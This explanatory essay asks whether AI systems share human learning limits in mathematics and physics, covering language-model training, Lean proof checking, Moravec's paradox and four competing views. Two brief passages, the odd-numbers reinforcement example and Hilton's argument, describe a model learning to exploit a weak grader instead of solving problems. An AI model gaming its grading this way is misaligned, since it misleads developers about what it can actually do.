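# Whether AI systems face the same learning limits as humans in mathematics and physics

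## The question and the terms needed to follow it

People learn advanced mathematics and physics slowly, and few get far. Those who reach the research frontier have usually spent twelve years at school and most of another decade at university. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce new mathematical results within hours. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released hundreds of papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. But such systems have also failed at things that people find easy. A few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not multiply numbers consistently, as the LessWrong writer djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Even in the October release, three papers had to be withdrawn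 because of a sign error, according to the mathematics blog Xena in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

A learning limit is anything that restricts what a learner can learn, how fast, or from how little data. People clearly have such limits in abstract domains, which are fields such as pure mathematics and theoretical physics where most of the work is reasoning about symbols and structures. It is much less clear whether machines have the same limits, different ones, or none near the human level.

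Accounts of what AI can do in mathematics go out of date within months. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats that as the tipping point. According to Plus Maths's *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from about the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in computer-checked mathematics, calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems". By December 2026 AI systems had settled dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, some with heavy human involvement. So in parts of mathematics AI has already passed the human ceiling, the best that people, alone or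 together, have managed in a domain. But OpenAI's October results cover fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems that the company posed to its model.

### Three senses of a learning limit

Comparing a student's twenty years with a model's three hours is not quite fair, because the student spends those years learning, while the trained model spends those hours using what it has already learned. A trained mathematician can be quick too. One who learned the necessary algebra long ago can prove in seconds that the sum of two odd numbers is even. To compare learners, we have to ask three different questions about the learning itself.

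One kind of limit is on what a learner can ever acquire, however much time and teaching it gets. A learner that can only memorize a table of sums could store 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and a billion more entries, but it could never learn the theorem that any two odd numbers add to an even number, because the theorem covers infinitely many pairs. To learn the theorem, it would need some way to represent "any odd number", for instance as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number.

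Learning speed is a separate matter, measured in hours of study for a person and in hours or computing operations for a machine. Faster chips shorten a model's training without changing what the model knows at the end. Once one model has learned the algebra of odd numbers, its developer can also run a thousand copies that all know it, whereas every child has to learn it from the beginning.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. It can be measured by the smallest number of examples after which the learner's error stays below a chosen level. A more sample-efficient learner needs fewer examples. A child might see why the sum of two odd numbers is even after pairing up a few piles of buttons and noticing that the two leftover buttons form a pair, while a language model encounters the same fact in a great many textbooks, web pages and homework forums.

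People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another, which leads to bad arguments. For example, a model that needs far more text than a person is inefficient with data, but this does not show that it will stop at a lower level. If the text exists and computing is cheap, the model may still reach the same level sooner and go further. Similarly, a model's speed at the problems it can solve is no evidence that it can solve the rest.

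### How a language model is built and used

Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

Developers first set the parameters by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Give it "the sum of two odd numbers is" and it assigns some probability to "even", some to "odd", some to "always". The training procedure compares this with the token that actually follows and nudges the parameters so that the right token becomes a little more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The usual score is the average surprise per token:

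loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave the correct token before seeing it. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "even" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.99 adds only 0.01. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

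Pretraining is still improving models. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Raschka welcomed the results as rare evidence from a closed laboratory. However, they measure only how well the models predict one company's code, and a lower log-perplexity does not by itself show which theorems a model can prove.

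A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and human text contains wrong homework as well as right. Asked to prove the theorem about odd numbers, it may write a proof, or a plausible mistake, or a list of further exercises. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose that it makes three attempts at the theorem:

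- The first computes 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and concludes that the sum is always even.
- The second writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and concludes that the sum is even. This covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.
- The third writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2a + 2b + 2, and rewrites that as 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number.

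Only the last is a proof. A scorer that grades only the final word, "even", rewards all three equally, so the model learns that checking two cases is enough. What a model learns through reinforcement learning depends heavily on how well the scorer distinguishes good work from bad.

The lines of algebra in the third attempt are a small chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a line such as "m = 2a + 1" is available to every later step, much as it would be on scratch paper. For hard problems the chain gets very long. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, between 1 and 20 million tokens for each of OpenAI's October results.

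The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once, including the question, any accompanying documents and the steps so far. The proof about odd numbers takes up almost none of it, but a long research project can overflow it, and developers then have to divide the work. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) compares the resulting systems to a research team. The systems choose an approach, divide the problem into smaller statements and look for a proof of each. Many attempts run at once, and some AI agents oversee the others and stop the attempts that lead nowhere. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work.

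The window also gives the word "learning" a second meaning. In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed, but if a user defines a new kind of number in the question, the model can reason about it for the rest of the conversation. In that sense it has learned something. A new conversation starts without the definition unless someone supplies it again or the system has saved it in a file, whereas a student who understands a definition usually remembers some of it the next day. Anyone who claims that models can or cannot learn something therefore needs to specify whether they mean learning in the parameters, during training, or in the window, during use.

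### Verifiers, formal proof and Lean

A verifier is a procedure that reliably tells whether an answer or a proof is correct. A pocket calculator can verify the answer to 3 + 5. The closest thing to a verifier for a proof in ordinary prose is an expert reader, who is slow and can miss a wrong sign in a long proof. For a more dependable check, mathematicians can write a formal proof, in which a program can check every step. Most who do so use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean's library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics.

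The theorem about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The part before ":= by" states that for any integers m and n, if both are odd, then m + n is even. The rest is the proof. The two "obtain" lines use the definition of "odd" to get numbers a and b with m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The last line gives a + b + 1 as the number whose double is the sum, and "omega", a built-in routine, does the arithmetic. If the last line gave a + a + 1 instead, repeating the mistake of using one letter for both numbers, Lean would reject the proof.

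Lean does not check that a statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which in its usual form concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the Lean version false, since zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass. A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is easier to overlook, because its proof would pass. For example, a careless author could state and prove that m + m is even only for odd m. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

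When a machine has written a large proof, Lean's acceptance of it is only the start of the checking. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked a proof of 17 million lines. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then went through an exported copy of the proof. Using several guards against a bug in any one of them, such as the one found in Lean itself in 2026. The checks took about a day. Pagel notes that no human has read the proof.

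Checking of this kind is also much easier for a person than proving. Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but he found that about ten hours of class were enough for him to check later, once models could write the code, that they had formalized his papers correctly. A verifier is useful for training because it can grade millions of attempts without a human reader, and it would reject the first two attempts at the theorem about odd numbers.

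### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI rank tasks by how hard people find them. School arithmetic is near the bottom, followed by university examinations, olympiad problems, doctoral work, and finally problems no one has solved. Forecasters identify the level AI has reached and estimate how long it will take to reach the next. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, used such a ranking when it placed the AI of late 2025 above students and below professors. When the research group Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt early in 2026 for the hardest problem AI could solve, he started from olympiad gold.

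The ladder has some support, since models won olympiad medals before they solved famous open problems. It is less accurate on the bottom rungs, because models could write fluent essays before they could multiply reliably. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa. The distances between rungs also differ for AI. Quanta Magazine points out that the olympiad results did not necessarily mean progress in research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. That was a reasonable caution, but AI went from an olympiad medal to a major theorem in about ten months, while a person needs many years.

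Tasks can be ranked by human difficulty only up to the hardest ones people have done. What a forecaster should expect beyond that point depends on why people stop there. If the cause lies in human brains, there is no particular reason to expect machines to slow down at the same point, but if the problems themselves become too hard to solve or check, there is reason to expect machines to slow down there too.

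## Four answers and the case for each

There are roughly four accounts of what stops people in mathematics and physics, and each leads to a different expectation for machines.

- The biological view is that mathematics is hard for people because brains are poorly suited to it. Machines need not share the difficulty.
- The shared-limits view is that the difficulty lies in the problems, and in what anyone can know and check. It therefore holds back people and machines alike.
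- The inheritance view is that models take over the concepts of the human mathematics they learn from, and some of its limits too.
- The different-limits view is that models have limits of their own, which come from their architecture (the design of the network), their data and the feedback they get in training. These match human limits only in places.

Some writers accept parts of more than one answer. For example, a writer can consistently think that brains make people slow at algebra and that neither people nor machines can tell in advance which new definition will be useful.

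### The biological view

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, but could hardly get it to see and move like a one-year-old. The computer scientist Narayanan quotes his explanation at length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) in order to attack it. According to Moravec, walking and seeing feel easy because natural selection has had a billion years to improve the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Abstract thought, he argued, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people still do it badly. He concluded that it looks hard only for this reason and is "not all that intrinsically difficult".

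Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, described what goes wrong when a person calculates. A clerk adding up figures recognizes the digits with abilities that evolved for spotting berries and mushrooms. The clerk's ancestors survived by noticing everything around them, so the clerk still notices the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and a worry about the family. Most of the effort of calculating goes into suppressing these distractions. Mistakes also do more damage than they did in the wild, because missing one digit can ruin the whole calculation, whereas a gatherer who dropped a berry lost only that berry. A machine has no distractions to suppress, and a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add better and faster than a human mind.

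This plausibly explains why people are bad at arithmetic, but proving theorems is a different activity, as Moravec conceded. He thought that people find proofs in geometry with the help of their deep ability to see shapes and symmetries, and that creative work depends more on such deep processes than on explicit procedure. Machines could sometimes use brute force to make up for lacking these processes. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1963 used large searches and arithmetic on coordinates to match the visual intuition of a fair human geometer. But Moravec expected humanlike reasoning to come last, after several generations of robots had acquired minds comparable to those of lizards, then simple mammals, then small primates. So he did not foresee that machines would prove research theorems before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, although people often cite him as if he had.

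Jacobs (2023), in *How good are humans at mathematics?*, goes further than Moravec and argues that people are only just intelligent enough to have built a civilization. *Homo sapiens* existed for hundreds of thousands of years before the circumstances were right. Once civilization started, it developed too quickly for evolution to make people much smarter, so the first species to build one should be barely capable of it. People should be even worse at mathematics, which contributed almost nothing to survival. They can do it only because abilities that did help them survive, such as pattern recognition, happen to be useful for it.

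Jacobs then argues that mathematics suits computers much as chess does. The rules are exact, and a program such as Lean shows that finding a proof amounts to searching through the permitted steps. If a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each, an exhaustive search would cover 10²⁰ sequences. If a language model's guesses narrow the choice to two moves at each step, only 2²⁰ sequences remain, about a million. Language models were still poor at mathematics when Jacobs wrote this, but he expected their guesses would soon be good enough to make such searches practical.

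The comparison with chess works better for short proofs than for long ones. A proof of 1,000 steps with only two choices at each step has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. A machine that finds long proofs must either guess right almost every time or invent intermediate results that divide the proof into manageable parts. Human mathematicians invent such results. Humans did not evolve to do algebra, but that fact alone does not show whether machines can invent them too.

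The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued more cautiously in 2023, when he forecast what language models would be like in 2030. He expected models to have different strengths from people because they learn from an enormous body of text rather than being shaped by evolution. By the time models could match people at something like understanding video, he thought they would probably be far ahead in mathematics, for which evolution did not specialize people. He saw no strong reason for models to level off at or below the human level. As a test, he proposed giving five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He thought there was a 50% chance that a 2030 model would solve more of them than the median professor, and do so faster.

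Steinhardt's second reason concerns learning speed rather than the brain's aptitude for mathematics. Copies of a model can share what they learn. If a million copies each learned for a day at human speed and pooled the results, the model would gain more than 2,500 years of learning in that day.

All these arguments weaken the evidence from human difficulty. If evolution did not prepare people for algebra, their trouble with it is a poor guide to how hard algebra is. But algebra may still be hard. Evolution did not prepare people to predict stock prices either, and that has been hard for computers too.

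### The shared-limits view

Stock prices are one of Narayanan's own examples. His complaint about Moravec's paradox is that nobody has ever tested it, although many researchers repeat it as a fact. A proper test would take a sample of all the tasks there are, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. He thinks that AI researchers have in effect looked at only half of the plot:

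| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely discuss the top left corner, because programmers solve thousands of such tasks every day. They also avoid the bottom right corner, where hardly anyone makes progress. Narayanan puts thousands of "NP-complete" problems there, which are computing problems that researchers have strong mathematical reasons to think no machine will ever solve efficiently. The tasks that get attention are in the other two corners, which fit the paradox by definition.

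An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each corner. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If we leave out the 50 tasks in the top left and bottom right, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. The correlation falls from 0 to −1, although no task has become easier or harder. The real numbers are unknown, and Narayanan does not estimate them.

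He also points out that tasks can change corners. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, researchers began training large neural networks on graphics chips, and machines quickly became much better at recognizing objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind this dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, so seeing had looked hard for machines largely because the hardware was missing.

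This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law, but it doesn't show which corner research mathematics belongs in. Moravec could be wrong about tasks in general and still be right that people find algebra hard because of their brains. So Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. He accepts that reasoning is new, but argues that it builds on abilities that animal brains acquired over hundreds of millions of years, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without them. The early reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, could plan how to stack blocks, but programs of that kind worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules and failed on real-world problems.

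Narayanan suggests two other things that might limit reasoning: a lack of verifiers and a lack of knowledge. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but there is no immediate and accurate way to check which of a million legal arguments are good. And a machine cannot quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if nobody yet knows the necessary medical facts. People face both problems too, so neither limit would be due to biology. He introduces both suggestions with "maybe" and allows that a breakthrough in reasoning could come at any time.

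The economics writer Noah Smith proposes another shared limit in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026). He thinks people may already be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, including drawing patterns from sparse data and turning them into judgment. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith thinks this limit could explain why AI has improved so much at mathematics and coding while ordinary conversation with a chatbot does not seem much more intelligent than before. He gives no measurements to support the idea.

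An example from geometry shows what a maximum of this kind could mean. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into regions. When the points are placed to give as many regions as possible, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Almost anyone would guess 32 for six points, but the answer is 31. A cleverer learner with only the same five numbers would have no better grounds for choosing 31, since both answers fit the data.

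In mathematics, though, a learner is seldom limited to five numbers. It can draw the sixth point and count the regions, or work out why the regions appear and prove a formula. Data are harder to get in medicine, and in physics a new measurement may require a new machine. Smith's suggestion therefore matters less for pure mathematics than for most other fields. He expects AI to overtake Tao there because he thinks computers are inherently good at mathematics. He holds the shared-limits view about judgment and something close to the biological view about proofs.

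### The inheritance view

A language model learns from thousands of textbooks that an odd number can be written as 2k + 1. It learns the concepts of a function, a group and a curved space the same way. Mathematicians settled on these concepts over centuries, partly because they work and partly because people can think with them. According to the inheritance view, a model trained this way may become extremely good at combining human concepts without ever going beyond them.

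In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that mathematicians develop philosophies and analogies that guide their work, and that he had not seen models do this. But he also wondered whether these philosophies and analogies are just a way to compress many ideas into a form that people can digest. If so, a model that adopts human concepts is adopting ideas compressed to suit human minds, and some of them may be a poor fit for a machine that can hold much more information at once.

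Others raise the same worry about what the models have produced. Back of Mind's *it's in the literature* doubts that the era-defining breakthroughs in mathematics came from the kind of work AI has done so far. A reader of that newsletter distinguishes between exploring a known space of problems and creating a new one. On LessWrong, Putera cites a remark about an admired proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, which says that a large part of mathematical research consists of finding new definitions and concepts. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) takes the summer's results as evidence of the models' limitations as well as their abilities, and rates experienced academic mathematicians far above them. That judgment came before the large releases of the autumn.

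Litt told Epoch AI that he would be impressed, and would change his mind, if a model made an interesting new definition, asked a good question, conjectured a new phenomenon or developed a theory. He had seen none of these. By September 2026 a model had solved the Erdős unit distance problem on its own, a result he found impressive. But the summary of his conversation with an investor, Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), still says that models combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but struggle to build theories or identify the right questions.

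One difficulty for the inheritance view is that people inherit their concepts too. Every mathematician starts from textbooks, and Litt says that most don't have many new ideas. He sees no sharp line between applying an old technique and inventing a new one, since a new technique may just be a hundred old things put together. Dismissing a machine's proof as "only recombination" requires a standard that human proofs would pass.

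Recombining existing ideas can also achieve a great deal. One of Smith's readers, who studied number theory, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a strange elliptic curve that lacked a property called modularity. This connected two distant parts of mathematics, and Andrew Wiles's proof depended on the connection. Mathematics is now so large that most people know only a tiny part of it well and seldom notice such connections. A model that has read nearly all of it could find many more, even if it used only human concepts.

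Reinforcement learning offers another way out. Hilton, in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, agrees that a fixed collection of human work is not enough to take a machine beyond people, and even thought this might slow progress for a time. But a model that attempts new problems and gets reliable grades can learn from solutions that no person wrote. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess this way, by playing against itself without studying human games. People still had to supply the rules and the aim of checkmate. In mathematics, people also choose the definitions and the problems, so self-training might remove the human inheritance from a model's proofs but not from the questions it works on.

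### The different-limits view

Years before ChatGPT, a LessWrong user asked in a thread, *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* The writer noticed that people usually imagine an AI with all the skills of a computer, including perfect memory and instant multiplication. This seemed strange, because a computer's circuits do arithmetic without learning it, and an amateur can build a simple arithmetic circuit in a weekend. People spend years learning the same operations and remain slow and unreliable.

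The writer doubted that neurons were the reason people are clumsy at arithmetic. People first learn sums through visual patterns and later store them as a kind of table in verbal memory, because vision and language are what they already have. A machine that learned other skills first might likewise fit arithmetic into those skills and end up just as clumsy. One reader replied that an AI could use a calculator, and another answered that people can too. Others debated recurrent neural networks, which read their input one piece at a time. These networks were so bad at addition that researchers used it as a standard test, although with enough engineering they could become much better at it than people.

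Later language models confirmed the writer's point. The computer running a model carried out billions of exact multiplications to produce each token, yet the model could still get a multiplication question wrong. This counts against the biological view, because the models had no distracting worries and no ancestors who foraged, but were still bad at arithmetic because they had to learn it. It does not support the shared-limits view either, since multiplication is easy and anyone can check the answer.

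Litt describes a similar unevenness within mathematics in "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time", an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* released on January 29, 2026. He said models were already better than him at proving contest-style inequalities. In algebraic geometry, his own field, they knew more than a graduate student does, but they mostly looked for the result in the literature and then went perhaps one or two steps further.

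He suggests two causes. There is probably more training data on inequalities, and it is easier to generate. Code also helps much more with inequalities, because a short program can search for numbers that violate one. There is probably no program to write for a question about "the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold", an object in algebraic geometry. Neither cause has much to do with what people find hard. The examples predate the advances of 2026, so the gap between these two fields may have narrowed since.

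Litt also warns against reading too much into the models' particular weak spots. He suggests thinking of a model as one more mathematician, since professional mathematicians differ mainly in what they specialize in. There were only three or four strong models at the time, and they tended to solve the same problems. Human mathematicians vary much more, and between them they had solved every problem on the benchmarks he was discussing. With so few models, some of their apparent limits could be accidents of how a few companies trained them.

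Litt also sees a limit in how models learn about new mathematical objects. Mathematicians play with a new object for months and work through examples until they develop an intuition for it, which Litt calls making friends with the object. When Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, was developing a theory of a new kind of space that he calls Gestalten, models could look up the paper but could not do much with the idea. To make a model familiar with it, developers would have to train a new model, which costs far more than asking a person to learn it. This is a limit on learning during use, and people do not have it in the same form. Longer context windows and saved notes may reduce it, but the familiarity Litt describes takes much more than reading a definition.

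Daniel Litt does not think that success in one kind of mathematics settles the matter. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, at odds of three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose, as Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him. But he had already told Epoch AI that the bet was a poor test of whether machines are better than people at mathematical research. Some mathematicians produce top papers much more cheaply than he does, and he still proves theorems that they probably could not prove in the same time.

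Hilton also sees feedback as the main limit. In fields with easy, automatic grading, such as board games and video games, researchers have needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI. Mathematics has such grading because a formal proof is either valid or not. AI was much less impressive at running a small business, which has no such grading. Hilton therefore thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman in mathematics while still doing worse than people at most office jobs.

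Hilton calls a machine "vastly superhuman" if it can take a problem for which a human mathematician could have found a proof in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. He thought that two things, together with enough scale, would probably be sufficient to build one. Developers need a way to generate problems automatically, with enough variety to cover the mathematics people care about and small enough steps in difficulty for the model to learn from. They also need a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements. Without one, the model may learn to exploit grading mistakes instead of solving the problems.

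If the biological view is right, AI should also be better at proofs than at running a shop, since shopkeepers rely on old social and practical skills. To tell the two views apart, we need a task that is new in evolutionary terms but has slow or unclear feedback, such as planning a country's pension system for the next fifty years. On the biological view, AI should beat people at this easily, because people did not evolve to do it. On Hilton's argument, AI should be slow to master it, because nobody can grade a million fifty-year plans.

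### Whether research mathematics has a verifier

Although Hilton and Narayanan reach different conclusions, both think that machines became superhuman at games because a program can tell who won, and that machines will progress more slowly where no such check exists. They classify research differently. Narayanan lists scientific research with law among the open-ended fields in which AI could not yet replace human experts, and he makes no exception for mathematics. Hilton treats mathematics, including its open problems, as a formal domain.

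Hilton is right about theorems that someone has already stated precisely, since Lean can check the proofs. People can use Lean too, but it can help AI systems improve much more, because they can make a million attempts and learn from every result, which no student can do.

Some people who replied to Hilton thought he was asking for more than necessary. One reader expected models to learn to check proofs in ordinary prose, as human mathematicians have always done, and expected the same skill to help in areas such as software. Hilton agreed this was possible in principle, but he considered machine learning less robust than people and expected models to need something more reliable to learn from as they moved past the human level.

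Another reply gives more support to Narayanan. It is that some mathematicians see deciding what to prove as the main bottleneck, and that is much harder to verify. Collas (2026) makes a stronger version of the point in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He calls theorems, proofs and refutations, which machines now produce, the "countable part" of mathematics. He regards them as a residue of the real work, whose product is human understanding. No program can grade that understanding, and even experts may need decades to see whether a definition was good. Hilton partly agrees, since he doubts that a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting.

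A verifier can check only some of the work in research mathematics. The October 2026 results came from that part, because people had already chosen the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model. But a model can also get some feedback on work the verifier doesn't check directly, such as inventing definitions, because a good definition makes a proof shorter or possible at all. With enough problems, a theorem checker could indirectly teach a model which concepts are useful. It would probably teach less about which questions are worth asking, since it accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is dull or deep.

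### What would count against each view

A single result can fit several of these views. A machine's proof of a famous theorem would support the biological view. It would also support the inheritance view if the proof only combined known techniques, and the different-limits view if the model had learned from unusually good feedback. The observations in the last column below would be harder to explain away.

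| View | What sets the limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Human brains, which evolved for other work | Machines with plenty of computing, data and reliable feedback stall on the same problems as people, at about the same level |
| Shared-limits | The problems themselves, and what anyone can know or check | Machines become far better than people at judgments that nobody can quickly check, such as which definitions will prove fruitful, with no more information than people have |
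| Inheritance | The human concepts and questions that models learn from | A model develops a concept that does not come from combining known ones, and mathematicians adopt it because it solves problems; or a model that has seen little human mathematics reaches the research frontier |
| Different-limits | The model's architecture, data and feedback | Models find the same fields and problems hard as people do, and this pattern stays the same when developers change the architecture, data or feedback |

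## What limits human learning in mathematics and physics

The biological view holds only if mathematics is hard for people because of specific limits in human brains that machines do not share. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured several candidate limits, and some explain much more of the difficulty than others.

### Working memory

Most people struggle to multiply 47 by 36 in their heads, even though each step is easy: 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. They have to remember 1,410 while they work out 282, which strains working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one time.

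In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reported in *The Magical Number Seven* that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. He concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry 23, while a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could repeat seven decimal digits would be able to repeat only two or three of these words, but about 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each. People managed about five words and about nine binary digits.

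People can remember more by grouping items into bigger chunks. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith did this with binary digits. The sequence 101000100111001110 is too long to repeat after one hearing, but if we split it into threes and label each group with a digit from 0 to 7, it becomes 504716, which is easy. Smith drilled himself until he could translate without effort. He could then hold 12 of the new digits, equivalent to 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40. Volunteers who had studied the scheme for only five or ten minutes also improved, but not as much as Miller and Smith had expected. Miller thought this was because they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

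Students of mathematics have the same problem, for example with the definition of a limit. A function f has the limit L at a point a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it. A beginner has to keep track of six letters and the order of "for every" and "there is", which leaves no room for the rest of the argument. A mathematician has room because they hold the whole definition as one chunk, "f tends to L".

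Miller's estimate of seven is probably too high, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items, which inflates the count. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that prevented this, for instance by making people repeat a single word while the list was presented. In those experiments, the limit was three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan illustrates chunking with the string "fbicbsibmirs", whose twelve letters an American can remember as four familiar abbreviations.

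Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think it has about four slots, while others think any number of items can share one pool of resources, with each item becoming less precise as more are added. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, offers a third account. He gave people lists of words and tested them on one word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list, and hardly ever with a word that had not been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. In algebra, that would mean remembering the letters but mixing up what they stand for.

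The nearest counterpart to working memory in a language model is the context window. Leading models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, enough for a textbook. They can still mix up parts of a long text, to a degree that depends on their architecture, but six letters and two quantifiers fit easily. Working memory is therefore good evidence for the biological view. However, it better explains why people learn mathematics slowly than why they stop, since anyone can write a number like 1,410 on paper instead of holding it in memory.

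### The speed of thought

People also think slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects almost a century of measurements and finds that people take in information, or act on it, at about 10 bits per second. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, so almost none of that affects what a person does.

The calculation for typing shows what the number means. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Slow fingers are not the main reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorized one in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, with very little movement. Other activities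 give similar numbers:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The range is wide, and reading is well above 10, but every number is tiny compared with what the senses deliver.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the information rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder while typing adds nothing, because the text stays the same. This makes the rate a rather poor measure for mathematics. A mathematician who works for a year and then announces that a conjecture is false has answered one yes-or-no question. That counts as one bit in a year, which doesn't reflect how much thinking the answer took.

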